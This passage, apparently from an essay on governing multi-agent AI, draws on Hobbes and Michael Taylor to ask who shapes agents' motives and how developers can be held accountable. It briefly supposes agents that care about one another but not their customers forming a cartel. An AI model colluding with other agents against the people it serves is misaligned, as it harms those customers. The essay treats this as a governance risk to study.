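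A removal test on language models would also have to separate two ways a rule could have a lasting effect. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a task, so a fine imposed then can affect later behavior only through the model's memory, and erasing that memory should remove the effect. A fine imposed during training can change the parameters. If software blocks every theft in training, an agent may never learn to refrain from stealing when it has the chance. It would then resemble Michael Taylor's villagers, who lost the habit of keeping order because the constables did it for them.

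### More power than a sovereign

A designer who shapes motives has a power that Hobbes's sovereign lacks. The sovereign may decide which doctrines people can teach, but his subjects can still privately disagree and hope for a better ruler. A developer can try to produce agents that never want to object. Hobbes based the sovereign's authority on his subjects' agreement, but that agreement means little if the ruler also trained them to give it. This is a more extreme form of Taylor's difficulty about the state. If a thousand agents vote for a marketplace's rules, the weight we give their vote should depend on who trained them.

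The danger extends beyond the agents. Someone also has to decide whose payoffs count in the group's total. Agents that care deeply about one another but not about their customers would be well suited to forming a cartel. Adding up everyone's payoffs can also favour an outcome in which a few people get nearly everything. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing games in which the best total was also fair, but a developer can't choose the situations that agents will face in the world.

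Developers can't avoid shaping an agent's motives, because training gives it some dispositions whether or not anyone planned them. A company that refuses to choose these dispositions leaves them to its data and scoring rules, but that doesn't justify letting the company choose alone.

Törnberg answers that people should keep authority over the agents' purposes and the risks the agents may take, and that those in authority should answer to everyone affected, record their decisions, give reasons and allow independent appeals. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that an AI system can serve its company perfectly and still do harm if the company's goals are bad. They want to align AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time, and argue that this needn't impose one idea of a good life. Their proposal depends on better ways of representing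 values, which they admit are still mostly theoretical.

Accountability also requires that outsiders can check what a developer has done. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes identifying which properties of agents lead to good or bad outcomes, then testing for them, so that regulators have something to measure. Independent testers would need access to the agents themselves, because a published list of intended motives doesn't prove that training produced those motives.

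Törnberg admits that appeals can repeat the original bias unless they are independent. It may be safest for one organisation to train the agents, another to write the rules they face, and a third to test both. No organisation could then both write rules to suit itself and train the agents to welcome them without the others' help.
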